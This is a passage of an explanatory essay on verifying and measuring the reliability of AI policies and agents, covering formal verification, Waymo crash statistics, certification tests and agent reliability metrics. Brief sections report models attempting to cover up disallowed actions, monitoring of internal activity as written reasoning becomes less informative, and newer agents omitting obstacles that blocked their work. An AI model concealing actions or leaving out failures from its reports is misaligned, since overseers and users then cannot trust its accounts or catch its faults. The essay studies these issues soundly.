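### Finding a fault and repairing it

The best evidence that readability helps with repairs comes from Bastani and colleagues. They used VIPER to produce a 31-node tree that plays a simplified Pong, in which the ball bounces off three walls and a paddle guards the bottom of the screen. The tree played perfectly in tests. They then used Z3, a program that solves logical formulas, to search for any starting position from which the tree would lose. There are infinitely many positions, so they couldn't check each one. They tried to prove that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always returns there, since the same argument then applies to the next bounce.

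Z3 found a counterexample. When the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle can swing back and forth and miss it. The researchers examined this case, found a part of the tree with a clearly bad action, and added one question at the top to avoid it. Z3 then proved in under five seconds that the repaired tree never loses.

The researchers could make this repair because they could read the tree. But they needed a solver to find the fault, even though the tree was short, and its perfect record had given no sign of it. The original network didn't lose in that case, although it might lose in others. A team that replaced the network with the tree because it was readable, without verifying it, would have felt safer while using a policy that could lose where the network didn't.

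Verification can also find problems that don't show up in the return. On the pole-balancing task, both a network and its tree earned the maximum reward, but neither was stable, because the reward only required the pole to stay above a certain height. The researchers then copied an LQR-based controller into a three-node tree and proved that the tree was stable near the balance point, using a close approximation of the physics.

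### Trust without understanding

Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone explained how it works. They relied on its long record, and people can trust a policy on the same basis as long as the conditions of use stay similar. A proof about the policy's behavior can give stronger grounds for trust, and it doesn't require anyone to understand the network.

Gross and colleagues verified their taxi networks this way. Their software starts from the first state, asks the network for its action, adds every state that could follow, and continues until no new states appear. A model checker, a program that tests whether a system meets a formal requirement, then calculates the exact probability of finishing all the jobs before the fuel runs out. For the 82 identical networks and five jobs, that probability was 1. The researchers then took five of these networks and raised the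 number of jobs:

| Network | 5 jobs | 6 jobs | 7 jobs | 8 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 23% |
| 3 | 100% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 100% | 88% | 18% | 0% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 94% | 0% |

The proof for five jobs was correct, but it did not predict these failures. It is also unclear whether understanding the policy would have helped, since the researchers leave open how differences in the input rankings relate to particular shifts. The method also needs an exact model with a limited number of states, and the full taxi model has 72,064.

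Other tools analyse the network itself, which is slow. Bastani and colleagues measured how much the inputs in Pong could change before a policy switched actions. For the tree, this took under three seconds per state. For a network, four of the five states took between 12 seconds and 11 minutes each, and the fifth was unfinished after an hour. Kohler and colleagues used newer software on very small networks and found that the time still grew exponentially with network size.

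None of this helps a patient who contests a dose. Even if 99% of doses are right, the patient needs the reasoning behind their own dose to find out whether it was among the other 1%. Rudin's argument is strongest here. It is weaker for finding faults, because a solver can do that better than a person reading the policy. Diagnosing some faults depends more on understanding the machine than on understanding the policy, as with the nearly uncontrollable system that Bernat and colleagues studied.

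### Large models

Nobody can draw a readable tree of a large language model that works as an agent, or list all the states it might reach. Researchers have tried to understand such models from the inside. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says Anthropic's team long aimed to explain models fully by breaking them down into understandable components. Over the past year, the team has moved towards work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, partly because it needs to catch misaligned behaviour as it happens in training and use. Google DeepMind's team announced a similar move away from full reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

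Part of this work is on monitors that inspect a model's internal activity directly. The team also uses interpretability to investigate incidents, such as attempts by models to cover up disallowed actions. These uses help people find faults and trace their causes, but don't give them a general ability to predict what the model will do in new conditions.

Lindsey thinks improving, evaluating and deploying such monitors is increasingly urgent because the main alternative, reading a model's outputs and written reasoning, may be becoming less effective. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) also warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could work less well as AI develops, and that the limits of many techniques are poorly understood.

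Evidence from inside a model is also better for showing misalignment than for ruling it out. *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026) quotes Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who is optimistic that interpretability can demonstrate misalignment but thinks that failing to find any "tells us little". A developer can therefore withdraw a model because interpretability tools reveal misalignment, but shouldn't release one just because they don't.

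## How is reliability measured, and has it risen with capability?

A buyer who can't inspect a policy's inner workings can still run it many times and count the failures. How much the buyer can conclude from the count depends on the number of runs, what counts as a failure and how closely the test resembles actual use.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose a policy fails in a share $p$ of runs, and each run is independent of the others. It gets through $n$ runs without a failure with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves plausible at the 95% level:

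$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

A hundred clean runs therefore rule out failure rates above about 3%, and a thousand rule out rates above about 0.3%.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applied this to road deaths. It used the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. Reported injuries are much more common, at 77 per 100 million miles, so showing the same for injuries would take only about 4 million miles without one.

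A single death raises the requirement from 275 million miles to about 435 million, because the 3 in the formula becomes 4.7. Two deaths raise it to about 580 million. Estimating the death rate to within 20%, instead of only showing that it is below a limit, requires observing about 96 deaths. At the human rate, observing that many would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars.

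*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that the mileage estimates from RAND, Mobileye and Volvo use the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when there are few crashes. The objection doesn't affect the 275 million figure, which comes from the exact formula, and it matters little for a count as high as 96 deaths.

Safer policies are harder to test, since their failures are rarer. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers of self-driving cars can't prove their cars are safe enough by test-driving them before release. Aviation has an even stricter target, one catastrophic error per billion flight hours according to Rabanser and colleagues. Showing that an aircraft meets this target by testing alone would take three billion flight hours without a catastrophic error, so the case that it is safe has to rest partly on analysing how its parts can fail.

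### The driverless record

When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode, almost always with a trained operator at the wheel. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, has since driven 271 million miles with no human driver, according to *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (Loupia, 2026).

That is almost exactly RAND's number, but it isn't enough to draw a conclusion about deaths. The threshold applies only if nobody died in those miles, and Waymo's published comparison combines deaths with serious injuries. RAND's benchmark also covers every kind of US road and vehicle, including motorcycles, whereas analysts cited in Quartz (2026) caution that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance.

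The evidence on injuries is much stronger. Over 220 million miles through March 2026, Waymo (2026) reports 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The Waymo safety page gives the difference as 47 crashes, which implies about 3 crashes, compared with about 50 for human drivers. With so few crashes, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 82% to 99% due to chance alone.

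Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) quotes the company's claim of 841 fewer crashes with any injury, an 82% reduction. That implies about 185 crashes where human drivers would have had 1,026. Random variation alone gives a range of only about 79% to 85% for the reduction. Both ranges treat the human benchmark as exact, although it is difficult to estimate for the same streets.

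An independent study found a smaller but still large reduction. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles over roughly 50 million miles, 68% below the human rate of 4.06. The headline of Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) indicates that Austin was an exception.

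A fleet can have a good average crash rate and still fail repeatedly in one setting. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that in November 2026 California regulators called Waymo's cars an "imminent hazard" and took them off freeways after repeated incidents in construction zones. The company then paused freeway rides nationwide. If construction zones made up a thousandth of all miles and the cars crashed there at 20 times the human rate, an overall crash rate 82% below that of human drivers would rise only to 80% below.

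### Counting failures properly

A crash count can mislead without the number of miles driven. Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled as its fleet there grew, but its crash rate per mile fell, according to *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (Enrico, 2026). Many reports of AI failures have the same problem. A list of a hundred incidents with an AI agent is little evidence of its failure rate if nobody recorded how many tasks it performed.

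Failures also tend to come in clusters, which makes a trend look more certain than it is. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* illustrates this with 479 disengagements, occasions when a test car left autonomous mode, from four companies testing in California between late 2017 and late 2019. Waymo's rate per mile fell by about 2.1% a month. The usual formula, which assumes independent events, gives this trend a standard error of 1.1 percentage points, which would be weak evidence of progress. Waymo's monthly counts varied about twice as much as independence would predict, and correcting for this raises the standard error to 1.6 points, so the trend could easily be chance. Cruise and Pony AI still showed improvement after the same correction.

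The 3/n rule assumes independence too. A hundred clean runs on one dry afternoon prove much less than a hundred spread over a year.

### A certificate for a policy nobody can inspect

*CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) turns this kind of counting into an acceptance test. The buyer can send observations to a vendor's policy and receive its actions, but can't see the network or how the vendor trained it. A run fails if the policy misses its goal or if its total safety cost exceeds a budget of 100. If the test checked only safety, a policy could pass by ending every run early.

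For each test setting, the researchers ran 10,000 simulated episodes and calculated an upper limit on the true failure rate. The limit extends the reasoning behind the 3/n rule to any number of failures. A policy passes if the limit is at most 5%. Testing many settings gives a bad policy more chances to pass by luck, so they divided a permitted error of 10% among the settings. With nine settings, each gets 1.1%. A policy that never failed could pass with only 88 episodes per setting, but a policy close to the 5% limit needs far more.

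The table shows some results without added noise. PPO is the ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm from earlier sections. TRPO-Lagrangian is a related algorithm that adds an adjustable penalty for safety costs.

| Simulated task | Algorithm | Misses goal | Over safety budget | Fails either way | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car driving to goals | PPO | 0% | 19.5% | 19.5% | 20.4% |
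| Car driving to goals | TRPO-Lagrangian | 1.6% | 3.0% | 4.6% | 5.1% |
| Simple robot moving to goals | TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.8% | 2.1% | 2.9% | 3.3% |
| Four-legged robot | TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.8% | 0% | 0.8% | 1.0% |

PPO's car policy reached its goal in every run but exceeded the safety budget in almost a fifth of them, so a ranking based only on task success would put it first despite those violations.

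Changing the car's mass and friction by 25% in either direction hardly affected this policy, which failed in 18.2% to 21.6% of runs (upper limits 19.1% to 22.6%). In the terms used earlier, the policy is robust to these changes but unreliable throughout. Adding random noise to its observations, with a scale of 5% of each sensor's range, raised its failure rate to 74.5%, mostly because it stopped reaching its goals. The same amount of noise in its actions made almost no difference. A certificate that covers changes in mass and friction would therefore be no use for predicting how the policy performs with a worn sensor.

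A pass or fail verdict can also depend on luck. The TRPO-Lagrangian car policy failed the test in undisturbed conditions, with an upper limit of 5.10%, but passed when noise was added to its actions, with a limit of 4.93%. The failure rates were 4.60% and 4.44%, a difference well within chance. Readers of such certificates therefore need the limits as well as the verdicts.

CORE-RL also certifies a minimum average return, but this bound is almost useless in the experiments. The same car policy averaged 23.4, and its certified minimum was −276.6. The calculation assumes only that returns lie within a fixed range, which the result implies is 20,000 wide. Failure rates are easier to certify because each run counts as 0 or 1.

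GS and colleagues trained one network per algorithm for each task, so their results apply to those networks and not to PPO or TRPO in general. They ran all the tests in simulation.

### When runs are better or worse

Many tasks have no sharp line between success and failure, so testers also measure how much the return varies. *Beyond Expected Return* (Flageat, Lim and Cully, 2024) describes an imaginary robot that cooks a superb breakfast 85% of the time and burns the eggs otherwise. A second robot always cooks a slightly less good breakfast. Both have the same average return, but the first robot's return varies more.

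To tell such policies apart, Flageat and colleagues suggest subtracting a penalty for spread from the average:

$$\text{score} = \text{average return} - \alpha \times \text{spread}$$

The main measure of spread is the median distance between a run's return and the median return. In tests on a simulated four-legged robot with noisy actions, this spread was about 119 for soft actor-critic and 0.9 for an evolution strategy, which searches by making random changes to the network. The more consistent policies had lower average returns.

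This measure can fail on the breakfast robot. Suppose a superb breakfast scores 10 and a burnt one scores 0. More than half of the runs score exactly 10, so the median is 10, the spread is zero, and the robot receives no penalty for burning the eggs. Flageat and colleagues chose the median because a few unusual runs don't affect it, but those runs may be the ones that matter in reliability testing. They also report the standard deviation, which would be 3.6 here.

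### Succeeding every time

Most benchmarks for AI agents that use software tools report the average share of tasks completed in a single attempt. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time on every task has only a 43% chance ($0.9^8$) of completing a given task eight times in a row. To raise that chance to 90%, it would need to succeed 98.7% of the time.

Over a set of $T$ tasks, where $p_t$ is the chance of success on task $t$, the all-of-$k$ success rate is

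$$\frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t^{\,k}$$

Agents with the same average can have different all-of-eight rates. An agent that always completes nine tasks out of ten and never completes the tenth has a 90% average and a 90% all-of-eight rate. If repeated attempts at a task are independent, the 43% is the lowest rate possible with a 90% average.

Some benchmarks count a task as solved if any of several attempts succeeds. This suits a mathematician who needs one correct, computer-checkable proof, but it is a poor guide for a customer service agent, which gets one attempt per customer. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* recommends all-of-$k$ reporting, which counts a task as solved only if all $k$ attempts succeed. To succeed, an attempt must also leave the right records and have no side effects.

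### Four measures of an agent's reliability

Rabanser and colleagues built the most detailed set of such measures. Their four dimensions of consistency, robustness, predictability and safety came up at the start. To measure consistency of outcomes, they run each task five times and calculate

$$C = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} (2\hat p_t - 1)^2$$

where $\hat p_t$ is the share of the five runs that succeed. A task scores 1 if all the runs agree, 0.36 if one differs and 0.04 if two do. An agent that always fails also scores 1, because the researchers wanted a measure of sameness that doesn't reward ability. With only five runs the scale is a little generous, and an agent that succeeded by coin flip would average 0.2. They also compare which actions the agent takes, in what order, and how much money and computation each run uses.

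Robustness is the agent's accuracy under changed conditions divided by its normal accuracy, capped at 1. If accuracy falls from 80% to 72%, the score is 0.9. To change the conditions, the researchers injected faults such as failed tool calls with a probability of 20%, altered the names and data formats in the agent's tools, and reworded each instruction in five ways that kept its meaning.

To measure predictability, they ask the agent after each task how confident it is that it succeeded. If $c_i$ is the stated confidence and $y_i$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, the score is

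$$1 - \frac{1}{T} \sum_{i=1}^{T} (c_i - y_i)^2$$

An agent's stated confidence is calibrated if tasks given 80% confidence succeed 80% of the time, and it discriminates if successes get higher confidence than failures. An agent that states 70% for every task and succeeds in 70% of them is perfectly calibrated, but a user can't tell from the stated confidence which tasks to check.

A language model judges whether each run broke a rule, such as changing a booking without authorisation, and how serious the breach was. Low, medium and high severity count as 0.25, 0.5 and 1. The safety score is

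$$1 - P(\text{violation}) \times \mathbb{E}[\text{severity} \mid \text{violation}]$$

An agent with minor breaches in 4% of runs gets the same safety score, 0.99, as one with severe breaches in 1% of runs, so a reader still needs to know how often breaches occur and how severe they are. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall score, which averages the other three dimensions, because an average could hide a rare catastrophe.

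### What fifteen models showed

The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that require browsing the web, working with files and reasoning in several steps. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, with a database that the agent can change. The researchers used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in the other 24.

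Overall reliability improved only slightly over those two years, while accuracy rose substantially. The gains were moderate on τ-bench and almost absent on GAIA.

Consistency was the weakest point. Models that could solve a task often failed to solve it again. They tended to take similar kinds of action each time but in a different order, and the amount of computation per run varied widely, especially on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. One proposed explanation is that larger models can solve a task in more ways, so their runs vary more.

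Calibration improved noticeably, and Claude models did particularly well on both benchmarks. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. Recent models also broke fewer rules. Their most common breach was a wrong charge or refund, and severe breaches were rare.

Most models handled faults and changed formats well but varied much more in how they handled reworded instructions. This is odd, because a failed tool call would seem a more serious problem than a customer writing "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription".

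Two features of the study may make progress look smaller than it was. Scores for handling faults and changed formats were already near their maximum, so they could raise the overall score only slightly. The researchers also turned off deliberate randomness in the models' output where they could, but reasoning models don't offer that setting and ran with their makers' defaults. Many of the newer models are reasoning models, so their variation between runs may be partly due to those defaults. Rabanser and colleagues also warn that the tests may overstate consistency, because agents in actual use may need more randomness to reach their best accuracy.

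Faulty benchmarks also distort the results. When the researchers dropped the 24 flawed tasks, calibration improved markedly, because errors in the answer key had caused some confident, correct answers to be marked wrong. With 26 tasks, an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of about 8 percentage points. The researchers acknowledge that two benchmarks are a narrow sample of what agents do, that they used only one software set-up per benchmark, and that the language model they used to judge safety can also be unreliable.

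### Does enough capability make reliability redundant?

Two agents with equal accuracy can differ in whether their failures are regular enough to work around. This difference disappears at perfect accuracy, since an agent that completes every task is automatically consistent and can always state full confidence and be right. One could therefore argue that developers should make agents more capable and let reliability follow. Rabanser and colleagues accept this in the limit of perfect accuracy but consider it irrelevant in practice, because agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks and researchers keep writing harder ones.

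The reply is right about agents with equal accuracy, but a large enough rise in accuracy guarantees more repeated success. If average accuracy is 60%, the rate of success on all eight attempts must lie between 1.7% and 60%, depending on how the failures are spread across tasks. If the average rises to 95%, the rate must lie between 66% and 95%, so even the lowest possible rate is higher than the highest possible rate at 60% accuracy.

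Part of the disagreement comes from how reliability is defined. In the engineering sense used here, an agent that always fails is unreliable, and every gain in success counts as a gain in reliability. Rabanser and colleagues set ability aside and try to measure whether an agent's failures are repeatable, foreseeable and mild. They describe their measures as a working version of reliability, not a redefinition. The classical definition needs a clear notion of failure and a known mix of tasks, and they argue that neither yet exists for agents. Their finding of slow progress means that, apart from the gains in calibration, people can't foresee the remaining failures much better than before. This is compatible with agents failing less often than they did in 2024.

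How much reliability matters depends on whether someone checks the work. A programmer who reviews every suggestion can make good use of an assistant that is wrong one time in ten, but the same failure rate may be unacceptable in an agent that issues refunds without review. Rabanser and colleagues concede that consistency isn't always desirable. A brainstorming tool, for example, should not produce the same ideas every time.

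### Newer models

Capability has risen quickly on some demanding tests. The Remote Labor Index gives agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent managed 2.5% when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, and Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. By the same reasoning as before, the share of projects that an agent would complete twice in a row has risen from at most 2.5% to between 17% and 41%. But the index doesn't show where in that range the share falls, or whether the agent can tell a client which projects it has failed.

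Evaluators also measure an agent's time horizon, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time, with length measured by how long a skilled person would take. The horizon for 80% success is shorter. If the agent has a constant chance of a decisive mistake in each minute of such work, the probability of success on a task of length $t$ is

$$S(t) = 2^{-t/h}$$

where $h$ is the horizon for 50% success. An agent with a horizon of eight hours at 50% would then have one of about 2.6 hours at 80% and only 7 minutes at 99%. If its 50% horizon doubled to 16 hours, the others would double too, and its failure rate on one-hour tasks would fall from 8.3% to 4.2%. On this model, greater capability does bring greater reliability on any fixed task, but the length of task that people can safely leave to the agent is always a small fraction of the headline figure. Real agents may depart from the model,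 for example by getting stuck on some short tasks every time, so evaluators have to measure the stricter horizons directly.

OpenAI's evidence from November 2026 is similarly mixed. Its new GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than GPT-6 Astra did. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in OpenAI's coding agent substantially reduced these omissions, so the problem seems at least partly correctable.

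Unreported failures can cancel much of the benefit of a lower failure rate. If an agent fails five tasks out of 100 and reports them, its user only has to look at those five. Without the reports, the user has to check all 100 to find them.
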